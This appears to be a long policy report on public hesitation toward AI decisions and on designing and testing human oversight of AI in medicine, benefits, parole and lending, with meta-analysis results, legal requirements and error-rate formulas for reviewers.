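The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task and the participants, so a meta-analysis, which combines many studies, shows the general pattern better. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human when they think both that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer the human. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer,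 where patients often want a doctor even though an AI is more accurate, because they feel the decision requires an understanding of their circumstances.

The results use a measure called Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in terms of how much individual answers vary:

d = (average rating of the AI − average rating of the human) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

When both conditions held, d was 0.27, and otherwise it was −0.50, where a negative d means that people preferred the human. Suppose patients rate their willingness to use each provider from 1 to 7, and the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their average, is 1.5. A d of −0.50 then means that the AI's average rating is three quarters of a point lower than the human's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human will be higher than a randomly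 chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

This is a moderate preference. It looks small next to surveys in which over 90% of people refuse to let AI decide alone, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who rates the AI slightly below the doctor may still choose the doctor every time, so a hospital can't use d to estimate how many patients would refuse.

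The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives d for each combination of the two conditions, leaving out eight extreme results:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI does not seem more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The top right cell matters most for medicine and benefits, because it suggests that a reputation for superior performance isn't enough to overcome aversion where people want personal treatment. It also has the least evidence, with 27 results from 3,400 people. Studies vary widely even in the favourable cell, where four out of five new studies would be expected to produce a d between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find aversion.

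According to MIT Sloan, coders working for the researchers, rather than the participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much personal treatment the setting called for, so "perceived" refers to the coders' judgments. The newest articles in the analysis date from 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and AI may now seem capable in settings where it didn't then. An authoriser can therefore rely more on the two conditions than on any list of decisions that meet them, and can ask the people affected how capable AI seems of making a particular decision and how much personal treatment it calls for.

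*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a second meta-analysis, covers consumers' responses to AI and finds a smaller average aversion (d = −0.21). On the same bell-curve assumption, the human's rating would be higher about 56% of the time. The two averages are compatible because the −0.50 excludes situations where people prefer AI, while the −0.21 includes them. Aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies and had fallen over time, nearly to zero in the most recent years. The fall was clearest for judgements of performance and competence. People may therefore be losing their doubts about whether AI works while keeping their moral and personal objections, which would help explain why surveys about high-stakes decisions still find so much refusal.

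Consumer research also covers many products that make no important decisions, and a parole board should give little weight to evidence about shopping recommendations. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis by Li, Lai and Wang covering more than 119,000 people, separates AI that people use as a tool from AI that acts as an agent with some power to decide.

### Whether higher stakes increase aversion

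High-stakes decisions tend to be personal and morally loaded, so any of these features could explain why people seem warier of AI as the consequences grow. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found more aversion to algorithms in decisions with serious consequences (driverless transport, MRI scans and criminal case files) than in those with mild ones (dating, recipes and weather forecasts), but the two groups differ in much more than their stakes.

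Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, avoided this weakness by keeping the decision the same. They asked 150 German students to imagine managing a company and choosing an outside adviser, either a consultant who succeeded in 60 of 100 such decisions or a computer program that succeeded in 70. Half the students read that the decision would barely affect the company, and the other half read that failure could threaten its survival. Each student earned one euro if the chosen adviser succeeded, so the program was the better choice in both groups.

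In the low-stakes group, 17% of the students chose the consultant, compared with 31% in the high-stakes group. If stakes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100 (p = 0.056), slightly above the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a gap of about 27 points.

Filiz and colleagues point to a clearer result among the 99 business students, of whom 12% chose the consultant at low stakes and 36% at high stakes. But subtracting these students from the total shows the opposite pattern among the other 51, with 30% choosing the consultant at low stakes and 21% at high stakes. The numbers are small, and business students may have taken the scenario more seriously, but an effect that appears in only one part of the sample needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The high stakes were also imaginary,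 since a student who made the wrong choice lost at most a euro.

The direct evidence that higher stakes alone increase aversion is still weak. Even in the high-stakes group, 69% chose the program once they knew the success rates. If a hospital meets strong opposition to an AI system, it should check whether patients want personal treatment or object to a machine making a moral choice before attributing the opposition to the seriousness of the illness.

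### Whether hesitation is a mistake

Critics of public reluctance start with accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. They also cite an earlier review, which included predictions of parole violations and had similar findings. More recent systems offer larger gains. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced the results of a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose further tests. Park (2026) reports in the Korean news article *Better Than a Doctor* that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and web searches and 22% for physicians without them.

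In a hundred such cases, the system would miss 17 diagnoses, and the physicians, who could consult references, would miss 64. If this carried over to a hospital ward, a patient who insisted on a generalist working without AI would face a much higher risk of a missed diagnosis. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Defenders of hesitation reply that the tests differ from real patient care. The cases were simulations, and the study did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The physicians were generalists, and Park reports that the news site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams handle cases this hard. In an earlier version of the test, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the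 system scored 85% and the doctors 20%, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines.

The newer study addresses part of this criticism. Letting physicians consult references narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47, so poor access to information explains only a small part of it. Microsoft is also starting a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Supporters of AI can argue that few hospitals measure how often their own doctors misdiagnose people, and that it is unfair to require real-world evidence only for AI. This is a good argument for measuring both, but it doesn't show that the system works on a given hospital's patients. Until somebody has checked that, a patient who hesitates isn't ignoring any existing evidence.

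Equally accurate decision-makers can also distribute their errors differently. Suppose fifty officials and one AI system each wrongly refuse 4% of claims. The officials' mistakes are partly scattered, so a claimant whom one official refuses unfairly may succeed with another. If the system misreads a particular kind of payslip, it refuses everyone who submits one, every time they apply. People therefore have a reason to judge machine errors more harshly, because one visible error may be a sign of thousands. This reason was weaker in the forecasting experiments, where many participants had seen that the model's errors were smaller than their own.

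The reply is that a repeated error is easier to find and fix than fifty people's separate habits, and that officials can share a prejudice too. Both points are right, but the first assumes that somebody compares cases and looks for the pattern, and uniformity is a danger if nobody does.

The remaining argument is that AI makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for mistakes. A patient whose doctor misses a tumour knows whom to hold to account, but if an AI system misses it, the hospital, the developer and the reviewer can each blame another. Supporters of AI answer that organisations can assign responsibility in advance by rule or contract, and that most patients would rather have a correct diagnosis than someone to blame for a wrong one. That seems convincing for diagnosis, where patients and doctors want the same result. It is less convincing for parole or benefits, where the decision-maker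 has power over someone with opposed interests, who has a claim to an explanation even when the decision is correct.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating hesitation as a single belief. A patient who thinks an AI system misses more tumours than the radiologist may be wrong, and good local figures can show it. A citizen who accepts that the AI is more accurate but still wants a person to decide on parole has made no factual error. She is willing to accept some extra mistakes in exchange for human judgement. But those mistakes also affect other people, including the prisoner whom a less accurate board wrongly keeps in prison. An authoriser should therefore ask both the general public and those who would suffer the errors how many more they would accept to have a human decide.

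Hesitation is also not simply a result of ignorance. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, aversion was stronger in countries with higher levels of education and internet use. A comparison between countries can't show that educated individuals are more averse, but this one doesn't support the idea that reluctance will fade as people learn more.

### Which reasons monitoring could answer

Human monitoring can address objections to how a system performs, as long as the monitors can change outcomes. It does much less to address objections about who has the power to decide.

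| Reason for hesitating | Could monitoring answer it? | What an answer would require |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors destroy confidence | Yes | Staff find errors and correct the system, and people can see that they do |
| The AI ignores my circumstances | Yes | A reviewer reads the whole file and can override the AI |
| One fault may affect many cases | Yes | Someone compares results across cases and can suspend the system |
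| The tests were unlike real use | Yes | The organisation measures performance on its own cases |
| Nobody is clearly responsible | Yes, in part | Named people have the authority and the time to change decisions |
| I have no control | Not by itself | The person affected can correct the data and contest the decision |
| I distrust the institution | Not if the institution monitors itself | Outsiders have access to the records and the power to act on them |
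| Machines should not make moral choices | No | A person makes the decision, and the AI at most advises |

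## Deciding what the human monitor is for

A hospital can promise that a person will oversee its AI system without having decided what that person is for. The monitor might be there to catch the system's mistakes, to answer for them, or only to reassure patients. These aims call for different work, so a monitor who serves one may do nothing for another. Whoever authorises the system should write down the purpose before choosing the monitor, because otherwise there is no standard for judging whether the monitoring has failed.

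Most arguments for human monitoring appeal to at least one of five purposes: catching errors, keeping someone accountable, respecting a person's claim to have a human decide, gathering evidence about the system, and reassuring the public.

### Catching errors

A reviewer can catch a system's errors if she has information that the system lacks. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one person investigated the result. Someone who had only glanced at the flag would have refused her again.

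This purpose calls for case review before the decision takes effect, by someone with information that the system lacks and enough time to use it. To test whether the review succeeds, an organisation has to count the errors that the reviewer adds as well as those she removes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones.

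Suppose the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of these errors. She does more good than harm only if she changes fewer than about 2.1% of the right outputs to wrong ones. If an upgrade cuts the AI's error rate to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.5%, so a reviewer who used to improve the results can start to make them worse without working any differently. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Where a missed bleed matters more than a false alarm, the hospital should give it more weight.

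Reviewing only the cases that people complain about can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical automated grading system in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If the human reviewers grant these appeals, the grades become less accurate overall.

### Keeping someone answerable

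An AI system has no legal personhood, so nobody can sue it. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) bases one of its arguments for human oversight on this. Liability exists to compensate victims and deter carelessness, which requires a person or organisation that can pay damages and fears having to.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained why it can be hard to find such a person. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible while it works as specified in the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this division because neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss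 an important meeting. Nobody had enough control over the lift's behaviour to deserve the blame, a situation Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

Matthias rejects having an expert check every output as a way to close the gap for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because clinics would use the system precisely where they have no pathologist. He adds that nobody can supervise a machine that has better information than the supervisor or acts too fast to follow. If an organisation names a reviewer anyway, it has somebody to blame, but that person has no more control over the machine than anyone else.

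The gap is narrower for the person who authorises a system than Matthias suggests. A hospital director can't predict which patient the system will misdiagnose, but she can find out before launch how often it is wrong, decide whether to accept that rate, and choose where to use the system. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out any particular error. They can't, but the director is responsible for the decision to run a system with a known error rate, just as she would be with a blood test. Many current systems also stop learning once they are in use, so testing them beforehand is more informative than it would be for his lift.

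When no one is clearly responsible for a failure, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for its failure. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed operators who had shut off backup cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters where the accident began.

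In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the backup driver received three years of supervised probation, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The company had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to intervene. Federal investigators concluded that her failure to watch the road was the main cause, but they also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Elish's argument still applies when the operator is partly at fault, as long as her share of the blame exceeds her share of the control.

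Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish notes that the technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. A reviewer probably risks more blame when she appears able to see and stop an error, and organisations usually describe reviewers as able to do both.

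Answerability therefore calls for several named people, each responsible for what she controls. The reviewer answers for how she handled a case, her manager for how many cases she had to handle, and the authoriser for the decision to use the system. An organisation can test this arrangement by inventing a wrongful refusal and asking who would explain it to the claimant, who could correct it, and who could suspend the system. If the answer is always the reviewer, but she can't suspend the system, the organisation has made her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

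### Honouring a claim to a human decision

Some people want a person to decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The case for respecting this wish is that a person can respond to reasons nobody anticipated. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be. They also argue that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks why a student keeps failing, learns that the student looks after younger siblings at home, and extends a deadline. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would penalise the student.

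Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks whether this wish should become a legal right, and first considers what that right would mean. People choose every system's design and training data, so a right to some human involvement would already be satisfied everywhere. Huq argues that the right would add something only if it required a person's judgement after the system has classified the individual concerned.

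He then examines four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual consideration, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right. Machines often make fewer errors, and officials take many serious decisions, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving reasons. A human decision also does not guarantee dignity. In a passage that The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes, Huq observes that a claimant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger judge her flaws in a hurry than to have a machine do it. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that respects due process, privacy and equality.

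The comparison with real officials, rather than ideal ones, is the best part of this argument. It works less well against the claim in parole cases, because Huq would keep machines away from ethical or morally charged judgements, though he allows them to make predictions for bail and sentencing. His limits therefore separate forecasts from moral judgements in much the same way as the division described earlier.

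Huq also suspects that the next generation will lose the habit of demanding human contact. Even if he is right, an authoriser has to deal with the people her system affects now. But honouring their preference can do serious harm, and the harm may fall on others. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and returned to human decisions, which found far fewer of the pipes.

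If a person has a claim to a human decision, an official should hear them and then decide, with the AI advising at most. Reviewing the AI's finished output is a poor substitute because the reviewer starts from the AI's answer. A parole board can test whether its members are really deciding by having them record a provisional view in some cases before they see the AI's score. If they almost always abandon that view when the score differs, the score is determining the outcome. The board can also check whether its written rulings address the reasons prisoners gave.

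### Gathering evidence about the system

A reviewer who seldom changes a patient's outcome may still be useful, because her disagreements with the system can reveal patterns that no single case could show. If she overrides it twenty times in a month, and fifteen of those scans came from the same scanner, the hospital has reason to check how the system reads that scanner's images.

Overrides and appeals alone give a distorted picture, however, since they over-represent conspicuous errors and people who know how to complain. This purpose calls for a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody contests, and for reviewers who judge each case before seeing the system's answer. If a fault affects a share p of decisions, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one example is

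1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which reaches 95% when n is about 3 ÷ p. A fault in 4% of decisions therefore requires about 75 cases. If the misread payslip from the earlier example appears in one claim in 200, the agency needs about 600. These are minimums, because reviewers may not recognise the fault when they see it.

The organisation can test this kind of monitoring by planting known errors in the sample and measuring how long it takes someone who can correct the system to hear about them. Finding a fault does not by itself help people the system has already refused. An agency that discovers the payslip problem has to search its past cases and reopen the affected ones, or the claimants whose cases revealed the problem will not benefit from its discovery.

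### Reassuring the public

A human monitor can help people by reassuring them. A patient who refuses a scan because an AI will read it may miss the chance to have a tumour found early. If a doctor's involvement persuades her to have the scan, she is better off even if the doctor never changes a result. On this view, reassurance can be reason enough to employ a monitor who catches no errors.

The patient is reassured because she believes the doctor would notice a mistake. If the doctor would not, the hospital has won her cooperation through a false belief, and she has stopped asking questions that might have exposed a fault. *Humanwashing* compares such assurances to greenwashing and describes how the law can encourage them. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a reason to mention a "human in the loop" without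 explaining what the human did. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls the result "procedural theater", in which an official is present but exercises too little judgement to protect anyone.

Suppose the hospital instead tells patients that a doctor sees every result but corrected almost nothing in tests, and some of them still prefer to have her there. The objection about deception no longer applies, and satisfying a harmless preference is a respectable reason to employ someone. The preference is harmless only if the doctor doesn't make the results worse and her salary doesn't take money from testing that would prevent more harm.

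The people who feel reassured must also be the ones who gain, as does the patient who would otherwise have stayed at home. A prisoner can't take his case to a different parole board, so if a powerless reviewer makes him feel better about the process, the main beneficiary is the board, which receives fewer complaints. Reassurance alone can therefore justify a monitor in some voluntary services that meet these conditions, but not where people have no choice about who decides their case.

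Public confidence is easier to defend when it results from monitoring that serves another purpose. The form of monitoring best suited to building confidence is a check by outsiders who publish what they find, including the failures. An organisation can test whether the confidence is deserved by showing half of a survey sample the usual promise of human oversight and the other half an accurate account of what the monitors achieve. If the second group is much less comfortable with the system, the promise was misleading people.

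### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that governments should rely on human oversight to make an algorithm acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input, which none of the seven defined precisely.

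He finds two flaws in these policies. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight they require, because people follow wrong outputs and override right ones. Second, if oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, it legitimizes agencies' use of bad systems and shifts the blame to front-line staff. When Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed the officers' investigation, and so later did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

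Green also finds a contradiction in how courts have defended such tools. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence.

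His alternative has two stages. The agency must first justify in writing its decision to use the algorithm. It should reject uses that violate fundamental rights however accurate the system is, which for Green include facial recognition by the police. For other uses, it weighs how much individual discretion the decision needs against how well tests support the algorithm:

| | **Decision needs little discretion** | **Decision needs much discretion** |
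|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laypeople, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor the arrangement after launch.

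In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must respond to public comments.

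Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this evidence. Corrêa and colleagues cite Green and agree that oversight won't solve every problem, but they value it for more than quality control. A person can bear liability and take account of unusual circumstances even if she is mediocre at spotting statistical errors. They also expect oversight to become more effective with better research on why people miss AI errors. Green mentions a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His findings are therefore a reason to test each oversight arrangement, but they don't show that every arrangement will fail.

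Green has the better answer on accountability. He argues that even competent reviewers can shield the leaders who chose a harmful system from blame. Corrêa and colleagues nearly agree, calling appointed overseers the weakest link in the chain. The EDPS TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns against using a human presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Empathy is a stronger reason to involve a person, but only if that person hears the claimant rather than approving outputs from a queue.

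Green's proposal requires approval for a new system but not for current practice, so it can delay a more accurate system while officials go on making errors their agency has never measured. The written justification should therefore compare the system with current practice. A council may also approve a bad system, particularly if the people the system will judge are few or unpopular. But an authoriser doesn't need a new law to adopt the first stage, and a hospital without a council above it can still publish its reasons and invite objections before launch.

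### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight mainly as a way to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 14). Corrêa and colleagues explain that the Act divides the work of oversight among the provider that develops or sells a high-risk system, the deployer that uses it, and the people whom the deployer appoints. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26, the deployer must appoint people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

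The appointed overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it, and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require them to approve each decision, and it does not specify what share of errors they must catch. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving the choice of technical measures largely to the provider, which knows less than the deployer about where the system will run. The Act doesn't require the provider and deployer to cooperate on these measures before the system is first used, so an authoriser who buys a system should write that duty into the contract.

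These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

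Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, and the postponement doesn't affect it. It protects people against solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Green objects that this puts the burden on people already harmed by the decision, many of whom don't know about the right or lack the means to use it.

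European data protection authorities have said that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human review is only a token one, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it ruled in the SCHUFA case described earlier that a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The bureau had argued that it only did preparatory work and that the lender made the decision. The court was concerned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, since the lender often can't explain how the bureau reached the score.

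The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Regulators' guidance suggests that constant agreement with a system is a warning sign, but Green points out that pressing reviewers to disagree more often may only produce more bad overrides. A lender whose staff follow the score in 98% of cases may have an excellent score or inattentive staff. It has to examine the reasons in individual files to find out which, and shouldn't set an override quota to look compliant.

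Canada instead bases the human's role on a decision's likely impact. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has federal agencies rate that impact on four levels, from reversible and brief to irreversible and perpetual. In the 2021 version, which Green surveyed, a system could decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels. At the upper two, the process had to include specific points for human intervention, and a person had to make the final decision. Canada has since amended the directive, so an agency should work from the current text.

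Tiers of this kind direct scarce reviewers to the decisions that can do the most damage, whereas whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether a person took a real part in the decision. But the agency that wants the system also rates its impact, and has an interest in a low rating. The tier also determines only when a person must decide, not whether that person has the time and information to do so.

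### Choosing a form of monitoring

Once the purpose is clear, the choice of monitoring depends on how fast the decision takes effect, whether anyone can reverse it, how many cases there are, and who could notice an error. The number of cases sets a limit that organisations often ignore. If an agency issues 1,200 refusals a day and each file takes ten minutes to read, it needs 25 reviewers working eight hours without a break. With five reviewers, it can read only a fifth of the files, so it has to hire more people, issue fewer automated refusals, or admit that most cases will go unread.

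The visibility of errors is easier to overlook. A lender notices when a borrower doesn't repay, but someone it refuses never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. A reviewer who looks only at complaints and losses will therefore miss most wrongful refusals. The table gives typical answers for six decisions, and an authoriser should replace these answers with figures from her own organisation.

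| Decision | Time to act | Reversible? | Cases | Who can see an error? | Monitoring to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole ruling | Weeks | No | Few | The prisoner, if the board gives reasons | A person hears the case and decides; the AI at most forecasts risk |
| Head CT scan | Minutes to hours | Often not | Dozens a day | A radiologist with the image and history | Case review before the report goes out |
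| Benefit refusal | Days | Partly, if payments continue meanwhile | Hundreds a day | The claimant, or an official who reads the file | Case review of every refusal; random samples of approvals |
| Loan refusal | Days | Partly | Thousands a day | Often nobody | Random samples judged without the score; a person who can reconsider on request |
| Blocked card payment | Under a second | Usually, within hours | Millions a day | The customer, at once | Limits set beforehand; quick reversal by staff; review of overall results |
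| Emergency manoeuvre by a vehicle | Seconds or less | No | Rare | Often nobody until the harm occurs | Limits and a safe fallback, tested beforehand |

For the last two decisions, people have to set limits before the system runs, such as the largest sum it may block or the longest time it may hold an account without a person's agreement. They also choose what happens when the system meets a case outside those limits, and who can change the limits. The people who set the limits haven't seen the individual case, so this form of monitoring can't satisfy a claim to have a human decide it. If the harm possible within the limits is still unacceptable, the authoriser should refuse permission, because a reviewer who arrives too late won't reduce that harm.

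The Uber crash shows why the fallback matters. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to NHPR, but could not tell what she was or that she was heading into its path. With a rule to slow down for any object the system can't identify, the car would have slowed during those seconds whether or not the driver was paying attention. But a car that brakes for every plastic bag may be hit from behind, so engineers have to test such a rule on closed roads before anyone relies on it.

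## Testing whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

Case review protects people only if reviewers can tell the AI's wrong outputs from its right ones. An organisation can check this before launch by giving reviewers cases whose answers it already knows, including some that the AI got wrong. Green's doubts about oversight policies rest largely on experiments with other reviewers, so an authoriser needs results for her own reviewers.

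### Setting up the test

The test should measure the two rates from the earlier inequality. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate, f (there called s), is the share of right outputs that they change to wrong ones. The catch rate means little without the false override rate, because in a yes-or-no decision a reviewer who reversed every output would catch every error and make every right output wrong.

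The wrong outputs used in the test should be mistakes the AI really made, for example in a trial run on old files, because errors staff invent may be much easier to spot. The right answers should come from later events, such as a follow-up scan, or from several experts who judged the case without seeing the AI's output.

Reviewers should see the planted cases in their ordinary queue, at their ordinary speed, without knowing which ones they are. If half the cases in a special session are wrong, people will start looking for errors and will probably catch a larger share of them than on a normal day, when one output in fifty is wrong. Somebody also has to make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a real claimant.

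A hundred wrong outputs are enough to estimate c to within about 10 percentage points. Estimating f takes many more cases, because f is small and applies to nearly everything the AI produces. If reviewers spoil 10 of 1,000 right outputs, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

If the AI is wrong in a share e of all cases, the error rate after review is

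e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after review are the ones reviewers miss plus the ones they add. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong outputs and spoil 1% of right ones. An AI with a 2% error rate makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Reviewers correct 120 of these but spoil 98 of the 9,800 right outputs, which leaves 178 errors, or 1.78%. If the AI's error rate is only 1%, reviewers correct 60 of its 100 mistakes but spoil 99 right outputs, which leaves 139 errors, or 1.39%, more than the AI makes alone.

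Review breaks even when reviewers correct as many errors as they add, so that ec = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives

e = f ÷ (c + f)

For these reviewers, the break-even point is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. Review lowers the error rate only if the AI alone is wrong more often than this. The table gives the break-even point for other reviewers.

| | f = 0.5% | f = 1% | f = 2% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
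| **c = 40%** | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| **c = 60%** | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| **c = 80%** | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 5.9% |

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of f to c, so halving the false overrides lowers it as much as doubling the catch rate. The table also shows why the test needs so many right outputs. If c is 60% and f is somewhere between 0.5% and 1.8%, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 3%, and a hospital whose AI is wrong in 2% of cases still wouldn't know whether review helps.

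The calculation assumes that each override of an error yields the right answer. This is true when there are only two possible answers, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can replace it with another wrong one. If reviewers reject 60% of wrong diagnoses and find the right one in only three quarters of those cases, c is 45%. With the 2% error rate from the example, review would then leave 2.08% of cases wrong, slightly more than the AI alone.

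An organisation can't learn any of this from how often its reviewers agree with the AI. When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewers in the example agree with it 97.8% of the time. Reviewers who caught only 10% of errors and changed 2% of correct outputs to wrong ones would agree with it just as often, while raising the error rate from 2% to 3.76%.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to overlook something because the system didn't flag it, or to accept a wrong output. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call these errors of omission and commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission if she misses a bleed because the tool raised no alarm, and an error of commission if she reports a nonexistent bleed because the tool marked one. A test should cover both kinds of error, since someone who checks every alarm carefully may hardly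 look at the scans the tool didn't flag.

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but the experts also replaced correct assessments with wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

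Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at when doctors defer to an AI. They asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

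When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases. Those who thought none did kept theirs in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more kindly. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that cited sources make reviewers more careful, since a passage about the right disease can look like proof without supporting the answer.

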